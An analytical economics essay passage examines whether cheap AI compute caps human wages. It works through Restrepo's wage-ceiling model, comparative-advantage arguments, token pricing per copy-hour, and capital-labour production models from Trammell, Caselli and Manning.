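Compute need not take over supplementary work, but the wages of people who do it also face a ceiling. If AI could replace an hour of a hotel pianist's playing with 10 units of compute at $3 each, hotels would pay $30 for the compute rather than $40 for a pianist. If competition among pianists holds the price at $20, hotels keep hiring them because they are cheaper than the compute. But their hourly wage cannot rise above $30, even if the hotel's guests become a thousand times richer. Restrepo concludes that supplementary work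 could give people stable and familiar roles, but not rising pay.

All this assumes that enough compute can make up for whatever customers like about dealing with a person. Restrepo defends the assumption by asking whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were a tireless team of superhuman experts who knew them perfectly. He may be right about therapy, but Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, points out that a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 and that human chess now seems more popular than ever. No amount of compute can turn a chess program into a human player, so α is infinite for that work and copies set no ceiling on its wages. Susskind does not expect such tastes to protect all work, and he thinks it unlikely that people will always want a human doctor, however good the automated one gets.

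Where the ceiling does apply, labour's share of income has to shrink. Wages can total at most A times the compute-equivalent units of everyone's skills, while the income of compute is A × Q and keeps growing. The labour share therefore cannot exceed

human compute ÷ (Q + human compute)

where human compute is the sum of those compute-equivalent units. This fraction tends to zero as Q grows, although nobody's wage has to fall for that to happen.

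Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers now manage about 10^21, so 8 billion brains still have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. If computing capacity grew by 3.3 times a year, the rate that Epoch AI estimates for AI chips, it would match that of all human brains in roughly nine to thirteen years, and labour's maximum share would then be one half. But the brain figures are only a stand-in for α. A job might take far less compute than a brain seems to use, or far more if software does it inefficiently. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, so the exact figure hardly matters in the very long run.

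Wages never fall to zero, because a person who does useful work always frees some compute for another use. Restrepo also proves that total wages end up no lower than before AI if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Neither result guarantees that any one person will earn enough to live on. If A is worth 10 cents rather than $3, for example, the nurse earns $1 an hour.

### What comparative advantage proves

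Many economists answer worries about AI and jobs with the principle of comparative advantage, which Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. The economics blogger Noah Smith gives the best-known version in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argues that people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than them at everything. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because typing would take time he could spend on deals.

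AI's scarce resource is compute rather than hours in the day. In Smith's example, the compute needed for an hour-long doctor's appointment would produce $1,000 of value there, or $2,000 if used for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so it goes to engineering and the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment.

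Smith's numbers also imply a ceiling of $400 on the doctor's pay. She does a fifth as much work as the AI, so replacing her would take a fifth of the compute, which is worth $400 in engineering. Her actual pay is at most $200, because the appointment is worth only that much.

Then suppose that compute becomes plentiful, and its best use outside medicine is worth only $500. AI doctors are now profitable, and firms add more of them until an AI appointment is also worth $500. A human appointment is a fifth as good, so the doctor earns $100. If that value falls to $5, she earns $1. She still has a job, and her comparative advantage has not changed, since she is still a fifth as good as the AI at medicine and presumably much worse at engineering.

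Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy food. Susskind shows that task models of automation have the same structure as Ricardo's theory of trade. He agrees that the theory leaves tasks for people but doesn't imply that those tasks pay enough to live on. In his earlier models, workers are left with a shrinking set of tasks and wages fall to zero.

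In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute never reaches zero, but it doesn't rise with the size of the economy either, because suppliers meet extra demand with extra compute. Once software stops improving, the value of compute gradually falls and levels off at A. Smith argues instead that the value of compute in its best uses will keep rising without limit, because AI makes society richer and people spend the new wealth on whatever AI does best. He imagines a society so rich that people happily pay $300 for a haircut. Rich customers may be willing to pay that much, but they won't have to if a machine offers the same haircut for $10.

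The price of compute still caps wages when people specialise in the tasks where they have a comparative advantage. Trade theory might seem to imply that compute and people, like two countries, should each specialise, leaving some bottleneck tasks entirely to people, but Restrepo answers that Ricardo's example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. Suppose a small island trades with a continent where a barrel of wine takes as much labour as two rolls of cloth. The island is better at wine, so it makes only wine, but it cannot supply the whole continent. The continent therefore goes on making both goods, and nobody there will give the islanders more than two rolls for a barrel. The island gains from trade, but the continent's costs set the price. Similarly, a nurse does bedside care instead of scheduling because of comparative advantage, but the price of compute determines what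 an hour of that care is worth.

When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called high wages possible, not certain, and that the argument depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people. He now favours some restriction on data centres, so that they don't take too much of the land and energy people need. That may justify a restriction, but making compute scarce does not by itself raise wages. In the economy of power and repairs, cutting compute from 400 units to 100 doubles its price, which raises the ceiling on the repair wage from 1 to 2. But the wage falls from 1 to 0.5, because the repairers have less power to work with.

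Even a job is guaranteed only if trade between people and AI costs nothing to arrange. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, tiny transaction costs could make dealing with people not worthwhile. For example, if the doctor whose appointment is worth $1 needs $2 of compute to book her patients and check her diagnoses, the clinic loses money even if she works for nothing.

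## What an hour of copied work costs in 2026

The $5 copy-hour in the examples so far is based on an assumed chip price and running time, but few employers see either number. Most buy the work from a developer, who charges by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A 15,000-word contract is about 20,000 tokens. Developers charge more for the tokens a model writes, called output, than for the tokens it reads, called input. Output includes any reasoning the model writes before it answers.

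Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model for technical work at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so reading the contract once costs 16 cents. Small models cost far less. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra but $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna.

None of these is yet a price for labour. Anthropic's *Pricing* works through a one-hour coding session in which an older model, Claude Opus 5, reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The tokens cost 62.5 cents and the hosting costs 8 cents, so the session costs 70.5 cents. But an hour of the copy's time may replace much more or much less than an hour of a person's. If the session finishes a job that would take a programmer four hours, replacing each hour of her work costs about 18 cents. If she has to throw the code away, the session still costs 70.5 cents but replaces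 none of her work.

### From tokens to a copy-hour

An employer who wants the cost of a copy-hour has to count failures and human help as well as tokens:

cost of a copy-hour = (tokens + checking + set-up) ÷ (share accepted × human hours per task)

The three costs in the first bracket are in dollars per attempt. Set-up is the cost of connecting the model to the firm's files, writing its instructions and keeping it running, divided by the number of attempts. The share accepted accounts for failures, since an attempt that a person has to redo from scratch costs money but replaces no hours.

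Suppose a lawyer who earns $60 an hour takes two hours to review the 20,000-token contract. A copy of Fable 5.2 reads the contract and 40,000 tokens of the firm's guidelines, then writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, notes and comments. It works in about twenty steps, and at each step it must reread everything that came before. Anthropic can store this text between steps and charges $0.20 per million tokens to reread it. Storing the text costs $10 per million tokens, a quarter more than ordinary input.

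| What the copy does | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and stores text for the first time, including its own notes | 90,000 | $10.00 | $0.90 |
| Rereads stored text over twenty steps | 1,500,000 | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Writes reasoning, notes and comments | 30,000 | $40.00 | $1.20 |
| Total for one attempt | | | $2.40 |

At the ordinary input price, the rereading alone would cost $12.

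For the share accepted, there is a broad measurement to borrow. Experienced workers graded AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations, and they could use the best models' work as it stood about two-thirds of the time, according to Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*. Suppose also that the lawyer needs fifteen minutes to check each review, which costs $15, and that the firm spreads $20,000 of set-up over 10,000 contracts, which adds $2. Then

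cost of a copy-hour = ($2.40 + $15 + $2) ÷ (⅔ × 2) = $14.55

Of this, $11.25 is for checking and only $1.80 is for tokens. Halving the price of tokens would save 90 cents per copy-hour, while halving the checking time would save more than $5. Using a cheaper model may even raise the total cost. Claude Opus 5.5 has half the input and output prices of Fable 5.2 and would cut the token bill to $1.35, but if the firm could then accept only 60 per cent of the reviews, a copy-hour would cost $15.29.

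The wage ceiling also depends on the checker's wage. If lawyers' pay fell from $60 to $14.55 an hour, checking would cost less, and the cost of a copy-hour would fall to about $6. If pay then fell to $6, the cost would fall again, until pay and cost met at about $4.06. That is the ceiling if reviewers and checkers earn the same. If only a senior lawyer can do the checking and her pay stays at $60, the ceiling for reviewers stays at $14.55.

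### When the set-up decides

Thompson, who directs the research group MIT FutureTech, and his colleague Damian Saccocio argue in their article that firms automate a task when AI is cheaper than a person, not when a demonstration shows that AI can do it. Their group had studied about 1,000 tasks that computer vision might take over, across roughly 800 US occupations. After counting the cost of building, deploying and maintaining the systems, it found that automation would save money only on tasks that made up 23 per cent of the wages paid for all of them. A system that spots spoiled ingredients costs about the same to build for a bread factory as for a corner bakery, but only the factory saves enough labour to cover it.

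Language models lower this barrier because a firm can rent a general-purpose model by the token instead of commissioning its own. Most of the remaining cost is in finding out when to trust the model. Thompson notes that a two-thirds success rate could mean that AI always succeeds at some tasks and fails at others, or that it succeeds at any given task only some of the time. In the contract example, this difference matters more than the choice of model. If copies always handle leases correctly and always fail on mergers, the firm can send the mergers to people and stop checking the leases, and a copy-hour costs $2.20. If the failures are random, someone has to check everything, and a copy-hour costs $14.55.

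Real work seems to include both well-defined and open-ended tasks. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* summarises an October 2026 test on the group's own work, in which leading models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts.

Where wages are low, set-up costs can also outweigh the savings from replacing a worker with AI. Lu (2026), in *硅谷观察｜AI"人的平替"生意*, a column for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, interviewed Zhang Lei, whose company sells AI workers to clients in the Middle East. His team considered replacing a Nigerian graduate who had a European education, spoke four languages and earned about $100 a month. The compute for the same work would cost about $70, and Zhang concluded that the job was not worth taking on because the remaining $30 would not cover deployment, maintenance and the risk of failure. At a bank with about 20,000 employees, by contrast,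 his company's agents cut the time for a task from 30–60 minutes to 8–16 seconds, and the bank eliminated about 200 jobs held by foreign workers.

The number of workers replaced matters as much as their pay. If set-up costs $60,000 and each worker replaced saves $30 a month, replacing ten workers recovers the cost in almost seventeen years, and replacing 200 recovers it in ten months. Replacing ten workers who each earn $3,000 a month would recover it in about two months. The ceiling on the graduate's pay is therefore the $70 of compute plus the cost of set-up, maintenance and risk. If those extra costs come to $50 a month for each worker replaced, the ceiling is $120, and the graduate's $100 is safely below it.

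### Bills larger than the payroll

Some of the heaviest users of AI already spend more on it than on staff. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, told Axios in April that his team's compute cost "far beyond the costs of the employees" (Landymore 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*). OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). Some of its top researchers reach $23,000 (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

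These figures are total bills, so they don't prove that copies cost more than people. The cost per copy-hour is the bill divided by the hours' worth of useful work the copies do. At $150 an hour, $2,400 pays for sixteen hours of skilled labour. If a researcher's agents run up that bill in a day, they cost $60 per copy-hour if they do forty hours' worth of useful work and $300 if they do eight.

A lower price can lead to a larger bill. If the price of a copy-hour falls from $60 to $6 and a firm buys fifty times as many, it spends five times as much, mostly on work it would never have paid a person to do, such as testing a hundred variations of an idea instead of two. OpenAI also values its researchers' use at the prices it charges customers, which may be well above its own computing costs.

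The Nvidia remark is weaker evidence than it looks. Catanzaro's group works on deep learning, so part of its compute is presumably used for training and experiments that no employee could do by hand. Some AI use is also simply wasteful. Landymore describes engineers who compete over the size of their token bills, and reports that Meta partly bases performance reviews on how much AI its employees use.

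Copied work may not be cheap, because failed attempts also cost money. OpenAI estimates that its agents finished, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If every attempt costs the same, each success costs about 1.3 times as much as a single attempt for monitoring and four times as much for writing that code, excluding the cost of checking the work.

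A direct comparison needs people and copies to work on the same problem with the same budget. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a person needs about sixteen hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, to cut the training time by 1 per cent. METR then had agents try to improve on the record from March 2026, about 86 seconds, and counted the cost of both their tokens and the compute for their experiments. It looked for what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement.

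The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR attributes this to agents being able to find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run doesn't double the gain. If that is right, the cost of a copy-hour rises steeply as an employer hands over more of a job. Cheaper tokens would not have helped much, since experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR published these results in July, and developers have released stronger models since, so the horizons have probably changed.

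### How many copies the hardware can run

A profession's wage depends on both the number of copy-hours available and the price of each. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI how many agents the hardware built over about two years could support. An agent here is one model session that runs without stopping. They start with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need and that limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They use projected shipments of this memory between 2025 and 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could build, then multiply that by the number of agents one chip can run at once.

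The hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Running day and night, they would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, working as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

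These are hours of running time, not copy-hours. An agent that fails half its tasks or waits overnight for instructions may replace far fewer human hours than it runs. Li and Bye also warn that delays in building data centres could keep some of the chips idle.

The gap between the two kinds of model comes from how many sessions can share a chip. A leading model is too large for one chip, so a group of chips holds it and works on many sessions at once. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays the recorded work of coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that, on this benchmark, a GB300 served 57.5 agents per chip and the older H200 served 1.4. At 57.5 agents per chip, Li and Bye's 1.9 billion agents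 would need about 33 million chips. With a leading model, the same chips would run only one to five agents each.

The benchmark also shows why a chip's rental rate alone is a poor guide to the cost of the work. The rates of $2 to $5 an hour that Zhu uses are from 2024 and apply to the H100, a chip of the same generation as the H200. Customers who signed contracts for several years paid closer to $1.50. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, the hardware for each agent costs $2.14 an hour. A GB300 could rent for up to $123 an hour before its hardware cost per agent exceeded that of the H200, and at $6 an hour, each agent would cost about 10 cents an hour. The cost of the work can therefore fall even if a new chip rents for much more than an old one. Buyers may not get the whole saving, though, because demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, according to a November 2026 report by Epoch AI.

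Li and Bye's revenue estimate gives a rough check on what leading agents cost at list prices. They calculate that if a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Spread over a fifth of the agents, that is between about $9 and $90 per hour of running time, depending on which ends of the revenue and agent-number ranges are combined. If the copy took ten minutes, the $2.40 contract review would cost $14.40 an hour, near the bottom of this range. But if developers' revenue continues to grow fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than that, there could be a glut of agents, as Li and Bye note, and the list prices would be unlikely to last.

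### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied across tasks. OpenAI has said that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls about fortyfold a year. Tenfold over two years is a little more than threefold a year, so projections of copy-hour costs will differ greatly depending on which estimate they use.

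Price cuts continued in 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 60 per cent less per token than Claude Fable 5.1 and scores higher on nearly all the tests for which Anthropic publishes both models' results. Fable 5.2 costs 20 per cent less than Fable 5.1 and scores 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, compared with 17.9 per cent for Fable 5.1. If the two Fable models used the same number of tokens per project, the token cost of each successful project would have fallen by about 65 per cent, mostly because fewer projects failed.

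Meanwhile, customers are using far more tokens. OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August (Fortune, 2026), about a quarter of the $2,400 reported in November. In early October, Emberson based that estimate on the researchers' recent use, valued at list prices (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). The growth comes from more tasks, more agents at once and more computing per task, and the spending figures do not separate them. But the tasks are clearly getting longer. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering problem for days and direct more than a thousand other agents. A thousand agents that each used as many tokens as the contract review would cost $2,400, as much as OpenAI's median researcher uses in a day.

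An employer can have good reason to use more compute on the same job as tokens get cheaper. Suppose the firm has the copy check each contract review several times. This uses four times as many tokens per review and raises the token bill from $2.40 to $9.60, but the share of reviews the lawyer accepts rises from two-thirds to 95 per cent. A copy-hour then costs $14.00 instead of $14.55, and if tokens later fall to a tenth of their price, it costs $9.45.

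Falling prices affect wages first in work that models already do well, where the ceiling on wages drops until checking and set-up make up most of the cost of copied work. Work that models have only just learned may at first be too expensive to copy. If a project uses $2,000 of tokens and replaces twenty hours of a person's time, the tokens alone cost $100 per hour replaced, and an engineer who earns $60 an hour is still cheaper. If the price of the same capability falls threefold in a year, the token cost drops to $33 per hour replaced, and her job then depends on how much checking the work still needs.

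## Why average wages can rise when capital grows with the copies

Copies that review contracts for $5 lower human reviewers' pay because contract review expands while the rest of the economy stays the same size. But wages need not fall everywhere when copies enter every trade. Caselli and Manning (2017) explain in *Robot Arithmetic* that firms that cut their costs are likely to cut their prices too, and customers then spend what they save on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere.

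If a robot could do a person's job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, a kilowatt-hour would produce a lot of valuable goods, so power plant owners could charge a lot for it. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell, makes this argument in reply to people who expect wages to collapse and often ask who would hire them when a robot needs so little electricity. In Zhu's formula for the wage ceiling, λ × k × r, better copies reduce the amount of compute that replaces an hour of work, but they may also raise r, the price of that compute, if they spread through the whole economy.

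Take an economy in which

output = equipment^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

With 100 workers and 400 units of equipment, output is about 159. One per cent more labour adds two-thirds of one per cent to output, so workers in a competitive market receive two-thirds of output, or 1.06 each. If 100 copies that work exactly as people do join them, along with 400 more units of equipment, output doubles and the wage stays at 1.06 because each worker still has four units of equipment.

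If the copies arrive before the equipment, each worker has only two units of equipment and the wage drops to 0.84. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses the same kind of production function and shows that the copies' earnings fall too, because they are equally short of equipment. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares the arrival of robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the residents, wages return to their old level once investment catches up. If the mix differs, the residents' total pay rises, although residents whose skills are most like the newcomers' may lose.

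### Substitution and returns to scale

Trammell asks what would happen to wages after full automation, when AI and robots can produce everything people consume with inputs that cost less than people now earn for the same work. He assumes that capital grows very large while the productivity of human work stays fixed. The answer depends on returns to scale and on how closely capital can substitute for human work.

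If capital and people are perfect substitutes, a fixed amount of capital can always replace a person. If they are gross but imperfect substitutes, output can grow indefinitely with capital alone, but capital does not fully replace what people add. Today's economy fits neither description, because factories produce very little with almost no workers. In Trammell's table, a plus means wages rise, a minus means they fall, and a question mark means they could do either.

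| | Gross but imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns to scale | ? | – |
| Constant returns to scale | + | ? |
| Increasing returns to scale | + | + |

**Constant returns, imperfect substitutes.** Trammell's example, where A is the productivity of capital K and B is the productivity of L workers, is

output = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

wage = (√(AK) + √(BL)) × √(B ÷ L)

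With 100 workers, B = 1 and AK = 100, output is 400 and the wage is 2, so workers receive half of all income. If AK rises to 1 million, output is about 1.02 million and the wage is 101. Workers earn about fifty times as much as before, although their share of income falls to about 1 per cent.

*Capital and Wages* (Acemoglu, 2024) proves that more capital never lowers the wage if returns to scale are constant and technology stays the same. Under constant returns, payments to capital and labour together use up all the output. The owner of a new machine receives what that machine adds, so workers gain only if returns to capital diminish. In that case, every older machine earns slightly less, and the difference goes to workers.

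If returns to scale are constant and capital (K) and labor (L) are perfect substitutes, output is AK + BL, and the wage is B however much capital there is. Wages stop rising, but theory alone does not determine whether they stop above or below their old level. Korinek and Suh (2024) calculated that they would stop at a low level. Trammell objects that this result depends on which parameter of the production function is held fixed as substitution becomes perfect, and reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular reason for the one he and Suh chose.

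With increasing returns, wages can rise as capital grows even if capital and labour are perfect substitutes. In Trammell's example, output is (AK + BL)², where K is capital and L is labour, so the wage is 2B × (AK + BL), which rises with K. A larger workforce, robots included, allows more specialisation and makes each member more productive. If capital and labour are imperfect substitutes, people also gain from working alongside plentiful capital.

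If robots are perfect substitutes for people and returns are decreasing, with output equal to √(AK + BL), the wage is B ÷ (2√(AK + BL)). A hundredfold increase in the combined workforce of people and robots, AK + BL, cuts the wage to a tenth, because each worker has less of something that does not grow, such as land.

When returns are decreasing and the inputs are imperfect substitutes, crowding lowers the wage while plentiful capital raises it. In the square-root example, returns are decreasing when the bracket is raised to a power below 2. The wage still rises with capital as long as that power is above 1, meaning that doubling every input adds more than 41 per cent to output.

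Decreasing returns are probably much milder than that for now. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 per cent. If it stayed at 5 per cent, doubling all other inputs would raise output by about 93 per cent. Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation as long as the economy is not too different from today's, but an economy with billions of copies might well be too different.

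The table also treats all workers as one group. Trammell shows what can happen to two groups who cannot do each other's jobs:

output = (√(AK) + √(B₁L₁))² + B₂L₂

Capital raises the pay of the first group, whose work it complements, but the second group earns B₂ however rich the economy becomes. If most people are in the second group and B₂ is below their old wage, automation lowers most people's pay.

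### How much capital a robot takes

Under perfect substitution, wages settle at a level that depends on the equipment people work with. Trammell shows this by adding robots to an economy like the one with 400 units of equipment. A robot here is a copy plus the chips and machinery it needs to do a person's job, and making one takes R units of capital.

Owners can use R units of capital as equipment or as one robot, which earns the same wage as a person. If e is the equipment per worker, counting both people and robots, the two uses pay equally well when

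⅓ × e^(−2/3) = ⅔ × e^(1/3) ÷ R

The left side is what a unit of equipment earns, and the right side is the wage divided by the capital in a robot. The solution is e = R ÷ 2, which makes the wage ⅔ × (R ÷ 2)^(1/3).

| Capital per robot (R) | Equipment per worker with robots in use | Wage | Return on a unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robots available | 4 | 1.06 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
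| 8 | 4 | 1.06 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 32 | 2.12 | 0.03 |

At R = 8, the economy adds robots and equipment in proportions that leave every worker with four units, so the wage does not change.

At R = 1, a robot takes so little capital that owners turn more than half of the existing equipment into 233 robots. Output rises from 159 to 265, but the wage halves, so people's total wages fall from 106 to 53. The return on capital quadruples, which raises capital owners' income from 53 to 212. The wage always equals R times the return on capital, which is Zhu's ceiling applied to a whole economy. A robot at R = 1 takes an eighth of the capital it takes at R = 8, but the return on capital is four times as high, so the wage falls by half.

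At R = 64, nobody builds a robot at first, because the 64 units of capital it requires would earn about 8.5 as equipment and only 1.06 as a robot. New capital therefore goes into equipment, and the wage rises until each worker has 32 units of equipment and earns 2.12. After that, owners add robots and equipment together, and the wage stays at 2.12.

The wage may never reach the threshold, because the return on capital would first have to fall from 0.13 to 0.03. If savers refuse to invest for less than 0.13, equipment stays at four units per worker and the wage stays at 1.06. In Trammell and Korinek's model, the wage reaches the threshold through general technical progress, which keeps new equipment worth buying as it accumulates. They conclude that if machines can do all work, however expensively, rising wages will eventually make the machines worth building.

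Once robots are in use, halving R cuts the wage by about 21 per cent, and general productivity has to rise by 26 per cent to offset this. If robots and equipment both become cheaper by the same proportion, R and the wage stay the same. In this model, cheaper chips therefore lower wages only to the extent that they make copies cheaper relative to the equipment people use, and some of that equipment also runs on chips.

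### When capital earns more

The published version of *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) finds that new technology raises average wages if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as the data suggest they have. The working paper adds that at least one type of worker must gain in any case, and that all workers gain if people can move freely between occupations.

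Trammell and Korinek describe an economy that meets the condition about prices. Machines can build more machines without people, but making consumer goods still takes both machines and people. Output of consumer goods again equals capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3). If the capital in consumer industries grows eightfold, wages buy twice as much. Trammell and Korinek put little weight on this case because it depends on a particular form of the production function.

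*Robot Arithmetic* relies on constant returns, competitive markets and a fixed interest rate. The economist Herbert Simon had found much the same result in 1965, as *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) points out, and his version makes the role of the interest rate easy to see. If a unit of output needs a hours of labour and b units of capital, and sells for $1, then

wage × a + (1 + interest rate) × b = 1

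Suppose producing one unit of output takes a = 0.5 hours of labour and b = 0.4 units of capital, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The wage is then $1.12. A new method needs 0.25 hours of labour but 0.6 units of capital. It is cheaper at the old wage and interest rate, so firms adopt it, and competition raises the wage to $1.36 if the interest rate stays at 10 per cent. But if demand for capital pushes the interest rate up to 22 per cent, the wage falls to $1.07. The new method raises the wage only if the interest rate stays below 20 per cent.

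Caselli and Manning's general rule, from their working paper, is that the change in total wages equals the extra output from the new technology minus the capital stock times the rise in the interest rate. In Trammell's economy at R = 1, output rises by 106. The return on each of the 400 units of capital rises by about 0.40, so total payments to capital rise by 159. Total wages therefore fall by the difference, 53.

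Caselli and Manning see no clear reason for the interest rate to rise. In standard models, a higher return leads people to save more, and the extra capital brings the return back down. But at R = 1, the return stays at 0.53 however much capital savers add, because owners keep turning part of it into robots that need equipment. Caselli and Manning acknowledge in the working paper that their method would not work if robots were identical to people, since labour would no longer be in fixed supply. *Robot Arithmetic* is therefore a good answer to fears about machines that take over some jobs, but it does not settle what happens when copies can do all of them.

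Wages can also fall well before that point. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) model an economy in which families sometimes lose or use up their fortunes, so people will hold more capital only if its return rises. They fit the model to the rise in capital's share of US income from 34.5 per cent in 1980 to 43 per cent in 2014, and assume that automation raised productivity by 2.5 per cent. In the model, the return on wealth rises permanently from 6.5 to 7.2 per cent, and the average wage ends up 1 per cent lower. Capital owners can easily capture all of a productivity gain this small. Capital receives about a third of income, so a 10 per cent rise in its rental price takes about 3.5 per cent of output, more than the entire gain.

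In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because output grew enough to more than offset labour's smaller share. They also estimate that a lower labour share would raise average wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied.

A serious weakness of these estimates is that they depend on the units used to measure capital. For the United States, the estimate is that a 1 per cent fall in the labour share raises wages by 2.4 per cent. The US estimates are close to a simple case in which this effect is 1 less than the labour share times the logarithm of capital per hour worked. In that case, measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars lowers the logarithm by 6.9 and turns the gain into a loss.

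According to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026), Goldman Sachs economists expected AI investment in the United States to be about $600 billion in 2026, or some 2 per cent of GDP. They estimated that it had so far raised corporate borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points. This is consistent with a nearly fixed interest rate, but today's copies are still far from being able to replace whole workers.

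### Producing apart from AI

Restrepo's proof that total wages end up no lower than before AI relies on the fact that people could still produce without it. Suppose a small group with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce sets up a zone where nobody uses AI. Under constant returns, the zone is a scaled-down version of the old economy, so its members produce as much as they used to earn. The rest of the economy loses the output they were adding, which equals their current wages. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so the loss must be at least as large as the gain. The group's current wages must therefore be at least as high as its old ones.

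The argument applies only to a group with the full mix of skills, so wages in a particular trade can still fall. In the invented town with ten contract reviewers at $60 an hour and ninety other workers at $30, a zone of one reviewer and nine others would produce $330 an hour. After copies arrive, the nine others can earn $36 each outside the zone, or $324 in total. The reviewer would have to pay them at least that much to join her, leaving her at most $6 an hour, less than the $25 she earns in her new job.

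Restrepo's condition is that only compute and human skill are scarce. This matters because a zone that needs land has to outbid the AI economy for it. In Trammell's economy at R = 1, a zone has the same problem with equipment. People who leave to work without robots must pay 0.53 for each unit of equipment instead of 0.13, so they can afford only half a unit each and earn 0.53, the same as they would outside the zone.

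People who own four units of equipment each could take it into the zone and produce 1.59 each, as before, but they earn 2.65 by staying outside and renting it out. Only 0.53 of that is wages. Restrepo makes a similar point in a footnote, which says that even if other inputs are scarce, the combined income from wages and those inputs still rises. That rise doesn't protect someone who owns none of those inputs.

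The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds because Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute. In the economy of power and repairs, the wage fell from 10 to 1 once compute could do repairs. His result allows this because that economy produces no power without compute, and the wage is then zero. If computers have already raised people's pay by making their work more valuable, people can lose that increase when computers take over the work.

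### When capital moves away from workers

Even under constant returns and with no scarce land, wages can fall if capital finds a more profitable use than helping people work. In Trammell's example, robots can produce goods without people, while people can produce them with equipment:

output = A × robot capital + equipment^(1/3) × (B × labour)^(2/3)

A is now what a unit of capital produces in the robot sector, and B is still the productivity of human work. Owners move capital between the sectors until a unit of equipment also earns A. Solving for the equipment they leave with people gives

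equipment per worker = B × (1 ÷ 3A)^(3/2)

wage = ⅔ × B × √(1 ÷ 3A)

Suppose again that B = 1 and each worker has four units of equipment. As long as A is below 0.13, all capital stays with people and they earn 1.06. If A rises to 0.53, owners leave only half a unit with each worker and the wage halves. If A reaches 13, each worker is left with about 0.004 units and earns 0.11. A hospital might stop buying scanners for its human radiologists if the same money could earn a hundred times as much in a robot factory.

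This does not contradict Trammell's table, because the table assumes only one kind of capital. The two seem to conflict because the economy has constant returns and its capital and labour are gross but imperfect substitutes, a combination the table marks with a plus. Trammell says that people with a background in economics are especially likely to miss the assumption of a single kind of capital and conclude that better or more plentiful capital cannot lower wages.

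If A doubles, B has to rise by 41 per cent to keep the wage unchanged. Trammell writes in his post that equipment stays constant if A and B grow at the same rate, but by his own formula it shrinks. With these exponents the wage still rises, because the gain in people's productivity outweighs the loss of equipment. Trammell and Korinek call progress in the robot sector "labor-depleting" because it has the same effect on wages as making people less productive.

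Acemoglu describes a related way that saving can lower wages. Saving adds capital, which can encourage inventors to automate more tasks, and wages can fall if this response is strong enough. In his growth model, wages keep rising in the long run, but a higher saving rate lowers them at first and can also slow their later growth.

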